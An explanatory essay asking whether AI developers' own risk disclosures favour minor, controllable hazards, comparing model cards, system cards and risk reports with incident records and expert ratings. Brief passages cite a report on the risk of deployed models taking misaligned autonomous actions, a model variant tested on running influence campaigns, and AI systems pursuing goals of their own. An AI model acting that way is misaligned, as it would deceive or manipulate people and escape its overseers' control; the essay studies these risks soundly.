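# Do AI developers' own risk disclosures favour minor, controllable hazards?

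## What AI developers publish about risk

Companies that build artificial intelligence systems test them for dangers and publish what they find in documents such as model cards, system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports. These are self-assessed disclosures, because the organisation that writes them also built or sells the system. One criticism is that they give too much room to small hazards that a developer can test for and fix, and too little to hazards that build up slowly across a society or could end in catastrophe. Whether the criticism is right depends a good deal on the document, who wrote it and what the writer was free to decide.

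On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests in it. Outside groups ran others, and Anthropic used the outside groups' findings when it decided to launch.

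In one test described in that card, Anthropic examined whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A variant without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to distinguish between models, and because the people the model tried to influence were simulated. Both reasons may well be sound, and Anthropic published them next to the result, so readers can disagree. Still, the same company set the threshold, ran the test, judged the result inconclusive and reported it to the public.

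### The documents and where they came from

The oldest of the documents is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record of who made it, what it should and should not be used for, what data it was tested on, and how well it worked for different groups of people. They cared most about the differences between groups. Commercial face recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and buyers learned of this only after the systems were in use and the people affected spoke up. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers to report results by group, and by combinations such as age and race. Their two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. The model card was therefore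 developed around a hazard that developers can measure. The proposal also allowed companies to withhold sensitive details and training techniques.

People use a model inside a product, with filters, instructions, tools and monitoring around it. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare a model on its own to an engine without a car, and credit Meta with formalising the idea that risk is a property of the whole system. OpenAI used the name "system card" for its reports on the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and the language model GPT-4 in 2023. A system card in this sense is a long report that a developer publishes with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), covering capability tests, safety tests and safeguards.

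Developers use these labels less consistently than the definitions suggest. Google calls its documents for the Gemini models model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe Meta's 22 system cards as mostly explaining to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show. Anyone counting "system cards" across companies therefore has to check their contents first.

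Safety frameworks contain policy rather than test results. A framework names the severe dangers that a developer tracks and the thresholds at which it will act. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework to September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025. Most of the promises in these frameworks are conditional. For example, if a model turns out to give novices real help with a biological weapon, the developer will add stronger security and monitoring.

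The risk report is the newest form of disclosure. A system card accompanies each release and covers the new model, while a risk report covers all of a developer's models at a given date and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. Anthropic tried out the form in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned autonomous actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has committed the company to producing a risk report every three to six months.

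Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or posing as someone who would misuse it, to find its weak points. The resulting report may be published separately, but it often becomes a section of a system card. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then scored its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Such disagreement is common when scores depend on personal judgement, and someone then has to interpret them.

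Annual reports and other securities filings focus on risks to shareholders. A company with shares on a US exchange must tell investors each year about the main risks to its business, such as lawsuits, new regulations and lost customers. The filings cover harm that AI systems do to people outside the company mainly because that harm might cost the company money.

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | Voluntary or required |
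|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The team that built the model | People choosing a model or building on it | Mostly voluntary |
| System card | The developer's research and safety staff | Researchers, customers, journalists, regulators | Voluntary in origin; some laws now require parts of the content |
| Safety framework | Senior management, with board approval at Anthropic | Regulators, researchers, the developer's own staff | Voluntary in origin; some laws now require one |
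| Risk report | Internal specialists, with executives approving the text | Researchers, outside reviewers, the board | Mostly voluntary |
| Red-team report | Testers inside or outside the company; the developer often writes the published summary | Safety staff, other researchers | Mostly voluntary |
| Annual report or securities filing | Lawyers and finance staff | Investors | Required of listed companies |

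### Hazard, harm, risk and mitigation

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. Harm is the damage, such as a death, an injury or a stolen identity. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Mitigation is anything people do to reduce risk, from filtering a model's answers to setting rules about who may use it.

The difference between hazard and risk is important in reading these documents. For example, Anthropic acknowledges a hazard by treating Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. With its mitigations in place, however, it judges the catastrophic risk low, though not negligible. These mitigations include software that blocks dangerous exchanges as they happen, limits on who gets exemptions, payments to people who report ways round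 the safeguards, and protection against theft of the model.

A developer can spend fifteen pages on a hazard and, without contradiction, rate the risk as low once mitigations are in place. A count of pages or mentions therefore measures attention, which is a poor guide to how much danger the developer believes remains. The low rating also depends heavily on the mitigations. If they are weaker than the developer thinks, the hazard section may be accurate but the risk rating wrong.

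### A list of 24 risks from outside the companies

To identify what a disclosure leaves out, a reader needs a list of risks that someone else drew up. Several studies of developers' documents have used the same list, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues gathered documents that classify the risks of AI, extracted the individual risks and sorted them into categories. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in 24 categories under seven broader domains.

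Six of the categories give an idea of the spread:

- exposure to toxic content, such as hate speech or encouragement of violence;
- loss of privacy, when a system leaks personal information or correctly infers it;
- overreliance, when people trust or depend on a system more than they should;
- rising inequality and worse jobs;
- cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm;
- AI systems that pursue goals of their own in conflict with human ones.

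A developer can measure how much toxic content its model produces, retrain the model and measure again. It has no comparable test for the model's effect on wages, because that effect depends on thousands of employers and on every competing model. Developers' tests for the last two categories measure only what could contribute to a disaster, such as a skill or a tendency to deceive.

Slattery and colleagues collected documents that researchers, companies and others had written to classify AI risks, and found that the average document covered 8 of the 24 categories, with a range of 1 to 20. A system card that covers eight or nine categories is therefore typical, and its gaps are weak evidence that developers differ from others who write about AI risk. However, more than three quarters of the documents covered social, economic and environmental harms, so a developer that leaves these out is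 omitting widely recognised risks. Only 7 per cent covered harms that arise when many AI systems interact, and 3 per cent covered the welfare of AI systems themselves.

Slattery and colleagues did not rate how likely or how severe the risks on their list are. Anyone using their categories can show that a disclosure omits inequality, for example, but not that inequality deserved the space more than cyberattacks did. Slattery and colleagues also have not yet tested whether independent readers would sort the same risk into the same category, so counts of system card passages under the 24 headings may depend on who does the sorting.

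### What the developer decides

A developer that assesses its own system chooses which hazards to look for, which tests to run, which results to publish and how to summarise them. An outside assessor would face the same choices, but the developer has a commercial interest in the outcome and knows more about the system than anyone else.

Developers choose which hazards to cover before they run any tests. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered only a small number of catastrophic risks. Its August report covered three: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lists mass job loss and misleading information as examples of harms outside this scope. Anthropic openly acknowledges these limits and says it handles other concerns through its usage policy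 and its research on societal impacts. The selection fits only half of the criticism, because it leaves out diffuse harms, as the critics would predict, but deliberately includes catastrophic ones.

Testing leaves much to the developer's judgement. For each test in the September card, Anthropic chose whether to examine Mythos 5.1, which shows what the underlying model can do, or Fable 5.1, which is closer to what ordinary users get, and it noted which it had used. For models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip laborious studies such as uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Anthropic can also retire tests, and it intends to drop one that measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA synthesis companies and still assemble into dangerous viruses. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens,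 but Anthropic doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. That is a respectable reason to drop the test, though readers will no longer be able to compare its results from one card to the next.

Anthropic allows itself to redact its risk reports for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim for a brief justification. But outside readers cannot tell if a result was left out of the draft altogether. Developers also edit after publication. Two days after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 appeared in June, the company corrected mislabelled figures and a wrongly stated test setting, and listed the changes at the front.

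Few people will read 200 pages, so the wording of the summary matters a great deal. In the summary of the September card, Anthropic rates alignment risk, the danger of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as "low", up from "very low". The company first made this change in its August Risk Report and attributes it to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The size of the change is hard to judge. Bengio and colleagues observe that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical thresholds, which leaves the developer to decide where "low" ends. Developers can also revise the thresholds they do set. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and published a note of the change. Bengio and colleagues also found no established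 mechanism for pre-release checks on a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### First-party and third-party evidence

Evidence can come from the developer (first-party) or from someone outside (third-party), but in practice the two mix. For example, METR, a research organisation that evaluates how much AI systems can do without human help, ran its own tests on Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic summarised the findings in its own words in the system card.

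An outside review can reach its own verdict while taking a good part of its material from the developer. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, and later issued a second version of its review that anticipated changes to the report's public text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages that the public could not see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each conclusion that rested on non-public evidence. A reviewer with this access can catch a bad argument and object if a redaction hides something important, but will find it much harder to notice a test that the developer never ran or a hazard that it never thought to look for.

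## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A critic who says that developers write too much about minor, controllable hazards has to show which hazards are minor and controllable and how much coverage each hazard deserves, both of which are difficult.

### Four properties of a hazard

The phrase "minor, controllable" runs together four properties:

- severity, the amount of harm if things go wrong;
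- controllability, how far the developer can reduce the harm by its own action;
- measurability, whether anyone can run a test today that shows how large the hazard is;
- diffuseness, how widely the harm spreads across users, firms or institutions, so that nobody can trace it to one output of one model.

Controllable hazards are easy to confuse with measurable ones. Once a company publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download and run the model. The company can still measure how well the model writes malware, but it can no longer stop people from using it for that. Conversely, a company can make its chatbot less affectionate without knowing how many people have come to depend on it.

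| Hazard | Severity | Can the developer reduce it? | Can anyone test for it now? | Is it diffuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Catastrophic | Largely, if it runs the model on its own servers | Yes for the model's skill, no for a real attack | No |
| Toxic output | Usually small | Largely | Yes | Mostly not |
| Discrimination in hiring | Limited in each case, large in sum | Partly; employers decide how to use the model | Yes, though full results need employers' data | In sum |
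| Concentration of power | Severe or catastrophic | Only at its own expense | No | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Disputed | Partly | Partly, over months | Yes |

Help with biological weapons is a difficult case for the critics because it is a controllable hazard but not a minor one. Developers can test for it and block much of it, but the harm could be catastrophic. A system card that gives it fifteen pages would therefore support the claim that developers favour controllable hazards, but not the claim that they favour minor ones.

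Toxic output best fits the phrase "minor, controllable hazards", but specialists disagree even about that. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI specialists to rate the 24 risks in the MIT list and published some of their comments in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. One thought that better filters and moderation would reduce most of the harm from toxic content and that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years. Another pointed out that it had already caused deaths.

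A developer can test a model for hiring bias by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. A gap of one percentage point in interview rates would look small in a model card, but across ten million applications from the disadvantaged group it would mean 100,000 lost interviews. One of the specialists estimated that unintended bias in recruitment, insurance and lending costs more than $2 billion a year. The developer rarely sees that total, because employers choose the criteria and make the decisions.

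Concentration of power has no equivalent test. A developer could reduce it by giving up some of its own advantage, but one specialist observed that the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

Emotional dependence is hard to classify as minor or serious because people disagree about how bad it is. The specialists ranked overreliance, the category that includes it, 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but overreliance came eighth when they named the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may stand out more to people outside the relevant field, or that the severity scale may have missed part of the concern. The second explanation is plausible because the scale covered ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy, and none was psychological.

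### Skew, drift and the need for a benchmark

Skew is a mismatch at one moment between the attention a disclosure gives to hazards and the attention they merit. Drift is skew that grows over successive disclosures. A developer that devotes 40 per cent of every system card to toxic output may have a constant skew and no drift. But if its models meanwhile become much better at hacking, that hazard merits more attention, and the skew grows even though the 40 per cent stays the same. One lopsided card can be evidence of skew, but evidence of drift requires a series of comparable documents.

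Both ideas need a benchmark, a standard for how much attention each hazard merits. Skew for one hazard can then be written as a subtraction:

skew = share of the disclosure − share of the benchmark

A hypothetical developer publishes a risk report on two hazards. Hazard A causes 1,000 incidents a year at $10,000 each, a yearly loss of $10 million. Hazard B has never happened, but each year it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a loss of $100 billion. Its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is $100 million a year. In the report, 80 per cent of the pages are about A and 20 per cent are about B.

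If the benchmark is recorded incidents, A makes up 100 per cent of the record, and its share of the report is 20 points too low. If the benchmark is expected loss, A makes up $10 million of $110 million, or 9 per cent, and its share of the report is 71 points too high. The direction of the skew depends on the benchmark, so a critic has to name one and defend it before counting pages.

### Recorded incidents

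One way to test the claim is to compare what companies tell investors with AI incidents that have already happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and checked whether the filings mentioned that type of risk. The filings did so for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to social systems, such as damage to public information or democratic processes.

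That comparison works because each percentage is a share of the incidents within one group. Comparing the sizes of the groups is much less reliable, because the public databases miss some kinds of harm far more often than others. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, fewer than 2 per cent of harms would reach the database.

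Incident databases are especially likely to miss diffuse harms. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can go viral within hours, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never attract a journalist or a lawsuit. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that two of the main databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms measurable only over months or years. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists emotional dependence among the harms that rarely produce a reportable event. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn more generally that incident data tend to reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur.

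The answer can also depend on the unit of counting. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. Their estimate of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, apparently because a few of the 2025 entries covered many people. Neither comparison shows whether chatbots had become more dangerous or whether more people were using them.

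The incident record can also change because reporting habits change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that people report more incidents when AI attracts public attention, and that coverage may fall as the technology becomes routine. A developer's disclosures could then appear to move towards or away from the benchmark even though neither the disclosures nor the real harms had changed.

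Incident counts help identify known harms that a disclosure omits, but they are indefensible as the only benchmark for hazard B, because a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no incidents to count.

### Expert ratings and the 2026 Delphi study

Experts can rate hazards that have not yet caused harm. The most detailed attempt is the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and to qualify they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive research contributions. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

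Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. Participants did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

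| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive races that sacrifice safety | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

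Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic efforts, three of the risks in the table remained above 10 per cent, as did environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). No risk fell below 5 per cent.

Developers can test models for dangerous capabilities and for help with weapons, but they have no comparable test for competitive races or the concentration of power, which the panel rated about as severe. The ratings can therefore help show whether developers neglect severe hazards in general or only those they cannot test. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) later compared the ratings with large companies' public statements and found that the companies almost never acknowledged several of the top-rated risks.

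Each step up the scale represents roughly a hundredfold increase in financial loss, so hazards with similar mean scores can have very different expected losses. A hazard certain to cost $10 million scores 3. A hazard with an even chance of costing nothing or $100 billion also has a mean score of 3, although its expected loss is 5,000 times greater. In the table, the mean scores for dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05 points, but the panel thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 1.7 times as likely as one from false information. A critic who wants to compare severe hazards should use the probabilities rather than the mean scores.

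The probabilities may be skewed, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Of 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 took part, and only nine members of the whole panel reported working at frontier AI companies. The choice of panel could matter a great deal, because a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be less concerned because they do not know the arguments, or it may be that worried people choose to study AI safety. The survey's results are consistent with both explanations, so no panel is obviously neutral.

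Past accuracy has not helped much so far in choosing between forecasters who are worried about long-term risk and those who are not. In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analysed the first 38 questions with known answers and found the two groups about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and domain experts 24.6 per cent. Accuracy on these short-term questions had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk.

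Saeri and colleagues raise two further objections to their own results. The first is that the levels of harm may not be equivalent across areas. Permanent authoritarian rule sits at the same level as a million deaths, though it might be closer to a hundred million. The second is that they asked how bad each risk was, not how easily anyone could reduce it. A developer might have good reason to write more about a less severe hazard with many possible safeguards than about a severe one it can do little to reduce.

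The ratings show that many informed people regard the concentration of power as a serious risk, so leaving it out of a general survey of AI's dangers needs an explanation. But they are too weak to show that it deserves eighteen pages for every thirteen on false information.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is closest to ordinary risk management. ISO 31000, the international standard on the subject, advises organisations to rank risks by combined likelihood and impact and to put effort into each in proportion to its expected harm. However, figures for likelihood and impact are hard to find.

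*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes building risk estimates from models of particular scenarios. A model of a cyberattack, for instance, might multiply the number of attackers by their chance of success and the damage from each success. Experts then estimate how much a language model of a given ability would change each quantity, giving a best guess and a range. They discuss their reasons, revise their estimates and combine them. To limit overconfidence, the organisers give the experts practice questions and have superforecasters challenge their reasoning.

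This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, since a reader can dispute one quantity without rejecting the whole estimate. But each quantity is still a matter of expert opinion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the record of a workshop on the subject, reports that calibrating such estimates against real outcomes is still an unsolved problem, and that groups of human experts disagree so much that even their baseline is uncertain.

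Rough estimates can nevertheless be enough to show the direction of a skew. In the worked example, suppose that hazard B is ten times less likely than the critic thinks. Its expected loss falls to $10 million and A's share of the total rises to 50 per cent, so a report with 80 per cent of its pages on A still overemphasises A. The skew reverses only if B's yearly chance is below 0.0025 per cent, or one in 40,000. The critic and the developer can therefore disagree about B's likelihood by a factor of almost 40 and still agree that the report overemphasises A, though not on how many pages each hazard should get.

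They also have to agree whose loss counts. Allmendinger and colleagues distinguish financial materiality, under which a company has to disclose only what matters to its investors, from impact materiality, under which it also discloses harm to other people, even if that harm costs the company nothing. Suppose the company in the example is worth $5 billion and pays for all the harm from A. Its shareholders can lose at most $5 billion from B, so their expected loss from B is $5 million a year, half their expected loss from A. For them A merits 67 per cent of the report, and 80 per cent is a modest excess. For everyone else the excess is enormous, so an annual report can be well balanced for investors but still give a badly skewed account of what AI does to society.

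### Four premises and what would refute them

In its full form, the criticism of developers' disclosures consists of four premises:

1. Disclosures depart from a defensible benchmark.
2. They depart towards hazards that are minor and controllable.
3. Self-assessment causes the departure, and the state of knowledge does not.
4. The departure misleads readers.

Someone could accept the first two and reject the rest. They would then think that the disclosures are unbalanced, but that neither the developers' position nor the readers' understanding is the problem.

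To test whether disclosures depart from a benchmark, a researcher should choose one that suits the document's purpose before counting pages. If the share of pages given to each hazard matches the benchmark within its margin of error, the premise that disclosures depart from it fails. If two defensible benchmarks give opposite results, the test is inconclusive, and a critic cannot settle it afterwards by picking the more convenient one.

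The best way to test the direction of the departure is to compare pairs of hazards that differ in one property. Biological weapons and toxic output are both testable, but biological weapons are far more severe. If developers give toxic output more than its share and biological weapons less, that supports the claim that they favour minor hazards. If biological weapons get their full share or more, that counts against the claim. Weapons and the concentration of power are about equally severe on the Delphi ratings, but only weapons can readily be tested. If developers write at length about weapons and say nothing about the concentration of power, that would suggest they favour hazards they can measure or control, whatever the severity. This pattern would refute the premise as worded but leave room for the narrower criticism that developers neglect diffuse hazards.

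Testing the causal premise requires a comparison with independent authors who have no commercial interest in the model. If they had the same evidence about the same model and left out the same hazards, self-assessment would be a poor explanation. Existing research already gives some reason to doubt the premise. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 research papers from AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers focus more on injustice and tangible harm, while the safety papers mostly try to anticipate dangers from future capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the texts and classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields. A developer that recruits its risk staff mainly from AI safety could therefore produce a system card with little about inequality, even if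 nobody in the company wanted to hide anything.

But the ethics papers exist, so a developer that ignores them cannot blame the omission entirely on a lack of knowledge. Developers also influence what is known, because they decide which tests their own researchers build and how much outsiders can see. The strongest evidence for the causal premise would be a case in which a developer left out a usable result about a serious hazard while an outside assessor with the same result published it.

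To test the effect on readers, researchers could give one group a real system card and another group a version with the same facts but different shares of space for each hazard, then ask both to rank the hazards and estimate how likely each is. If the answers did not differ, the premise would fail for those readers. It would also fail if readers noticed the document's stated scope and looked elsewhere for the hazards it left out. The result may well depend on who is reading. A company choosing a model for customer service needs to know about toxic output and loses little if the card omits the concentration of power, but a legislator who takes the same card as a guide to the dangers of AI could set the wrong priorities.

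## Evidence from model cards, release reports and company filings

Researchers have counted what developers and other companies publish to test the first two premises, that disclosures depart from a benchmark and that the departures favour minor, controllable hazards. The largest counts cover almost half a million model cards, 186 sets of documents issued with new models, and the public reports of 200 very large companies. Most of these organisations write little about the risks of AI, and many write nothing. It is harder to establish whether those that do write about risks choose the wrong ones.

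### How many model cards cover risk

Hugging Face is a website where companies and individuals share AI models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 model cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such sections in 64,116 cards (14 per cent), but in 52,983 of these the developer had left the default template unfilled. Removing these and other sections without substance left 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of the total.

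Many developers had also copied their risk sections from other cards. Only 2,672 cards had a unique risk section. Copying can be sensible, because a developer who retrains someone else's model on new data inherits many of its weaknesses. But it means a fairly small number of developers wrote most of what the site's users can read about risk. Some of their descriptions were too vague to use, such as "makes mistakes", and others were extremely specific, such as "biases toward anime female characters".

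The 98 per cent of cards with no account of risk are evidence that developers disclose too little. They cannot show whether developers favour some hazards over others, because they discuss none, so any evidence of skew has to come from the other 2 per cent.

### Which hazards the cards mention

Rao and colleagues extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from those cards, copies included, and sorted them under the seven domains of the MIT list. They compared the results with an earlier version of the list, containing 967 risks, which they used as a record of what researchers worry about. They also compared them with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms drawn from news reports, which then held 869 incidents.

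| Type of hazard | Developers' mentions | Researchers' list | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | – | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| False information | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

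By subtraction, the first two rows together account for about 40 per cent of the researchers' list, compared with 81 per cent of developers' mentions.

Developers' share for discrimination and toxic content is 17 points higher than the share among recorded incidents, and their share for malicious use is 18 points lower. The researchers' list also puts malicious use well above the developers' figure. Both benchmarks agree on the direction of the gap for social, economic and environmental harm too, though its size varies from a few points to more than 16. Developers mention false information less often than it appears among incidents but more often than researchers list it, so the comparison for that category is inconclusive.

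The model cards differ most from the incident record in how little they cover malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 per cent of incidents. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. These harms don't quite fit the critics' account, because each has a victim and a sum of money lost, which makes them neither catastrophic nor diffuse. They are, however, hard for these developers to control. Someone who shares a model for download can reduce its bias beforehand but cannot police its use afterwards. The cards therefore give some support to the claim that developers favour controllable hazards.

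Rao and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that misuse depends on human behaviour that neither developers nor researchers can easily predict. One developer's model card for a video generator listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". That is accurate, but readers must work out whether the danger is fraud, fake pornography or political propaganda.

The researchers' list has no severity ratings, and it grows whenever someone publishes a classification of risks, so a classification that divides economic harm into six types adds six entries. The list's 18 per cent share for social, economic and environmental harm may therefore be too high a benchmark. The 4 per cent share among incidents is probably too low, because incident databases miss many diffuse harms. Power concentration, inequality, the devaluation of human work and environmental damage each make up between 0.1 and 0.3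 per cent of developers' mentions, which is low by either benchmark.

Model cards are not enough to determine whether developers neglect catastrophic risks. Less than 1 per cent of developers' mentions of risk, and less than 1 per cent of incidents, concern AI systems that pursue their own goals. But Hugging Face hosts many small models, and someone who publishes a tool for labelling photographs has no reason to discuss the loss of human control.

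The counts are also uncertain. Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract and sort the mentions, and it agreed with a human on 84 per cent of a sample of 50. Errors at that rate could easily distort the small categories, though they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 44 against 27 per cent. Rao and colleagues also report the same shares for the two largest categories, 44 and 37 per cent, whether copies are included or removed. Either copying made almost no difference to the mix, which would be surprising, or one pair of figures is a mistake.

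### Release reports and outside evaluations

Well-known developers publish much more than the average user of Hugging Face. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, gathered what developers had published at the launch of 186 models, including system cards, technical reports and blog posts. They scored the level of detail on each of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Scores ranged from 0 (nothing) through 1 (a vague mention) and 2 (a result with little explanation of the method) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). They applied the same scale to 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers.

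Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Half of the release reports had nothing on sensitive content, two thirds nothing on bias, and 92 per cent nothing on labour.

Part of the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected their sources. They scored each release report on all seven subjects and gave it a zero for every subject it left out. They found outside evaluations by searching for terms such as "bias" and "carbon", so a researcher who had never studied carbon emissions received no zero for emissions. A fairer comparison would include only the developers who covered a subject. Sixty-one release reports covered bias, and the published quarterly averages imply that these scored about 2.1. Developers who discuss bias therefore discuss it in reasonable detail, and the average is low mostly because others leave it out.

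About half of the third-party entries in the dataset, 1,388 of 2,719, concerned sensitive content, and none concerned labour. The share for sensitive content may be inflated, because a leaderboard counts once for every model it tests and "harm" was among the search terms for that category. Even so, the figures cast some doubt on the premise that self-assessment causes the imbalance, because evaluators with no model to sell also concentrated on the subject that is easiest to test. They could hardly assess labour, since only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. Outsiders also lack information about energy use. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some providers of computing power will not disclose a data centre's postcode, which an outsider would need to estimate its emissions.

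Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations of biological weapons and similar dangers, as well as effects on society as a whole, such as inequality and the concentration of authority. A developer can therefore score low even if it publishes a long and alarming system card. Anthropic's nine releases averaged 0.51, with zeros throughout for environmental impact and labour, although the company writes at length about weapons and misaligned AI. Google averaged 1.30, and the three releases by Elon Musk's company xAI scored zero on everything. These scores are good evidence that many developers leave out energy use and labour conditions, but they aren't evidence that developers favour minor hazards over catastrophic ones, since catastrophic hazards weren't scored.

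### Whether the imbalance has grown

The model cards and the release reports cover more than one date, so they can show drift, which a single survey of companies cannot.

*Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers the model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. According to Rao and colleagues, it found that fewer than 17 per cent had any content on risk. Rao and colleagues re-examined the same cards and counted 5,546 with risk sections, or 17 per cent, so they describe the 2024 figure of 14 per cent as a decline. Elsewhere in their paper, however, they give the 2022 count as 4,546, which is 14 per cent and would mean no decline.

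The share of cards with substantive content fell much more clearly, from at least 13 per cent (4,179 cards) in 2022 to 2 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, the number of cards on the site grew fourteenfold, and the number with substantive content more than doubled. The fall in share probably reflects many new users leaving the template blank rather than earlier developers becoming less candid. Rao and colleagues suggest that newer models are often adaptations of older ones.

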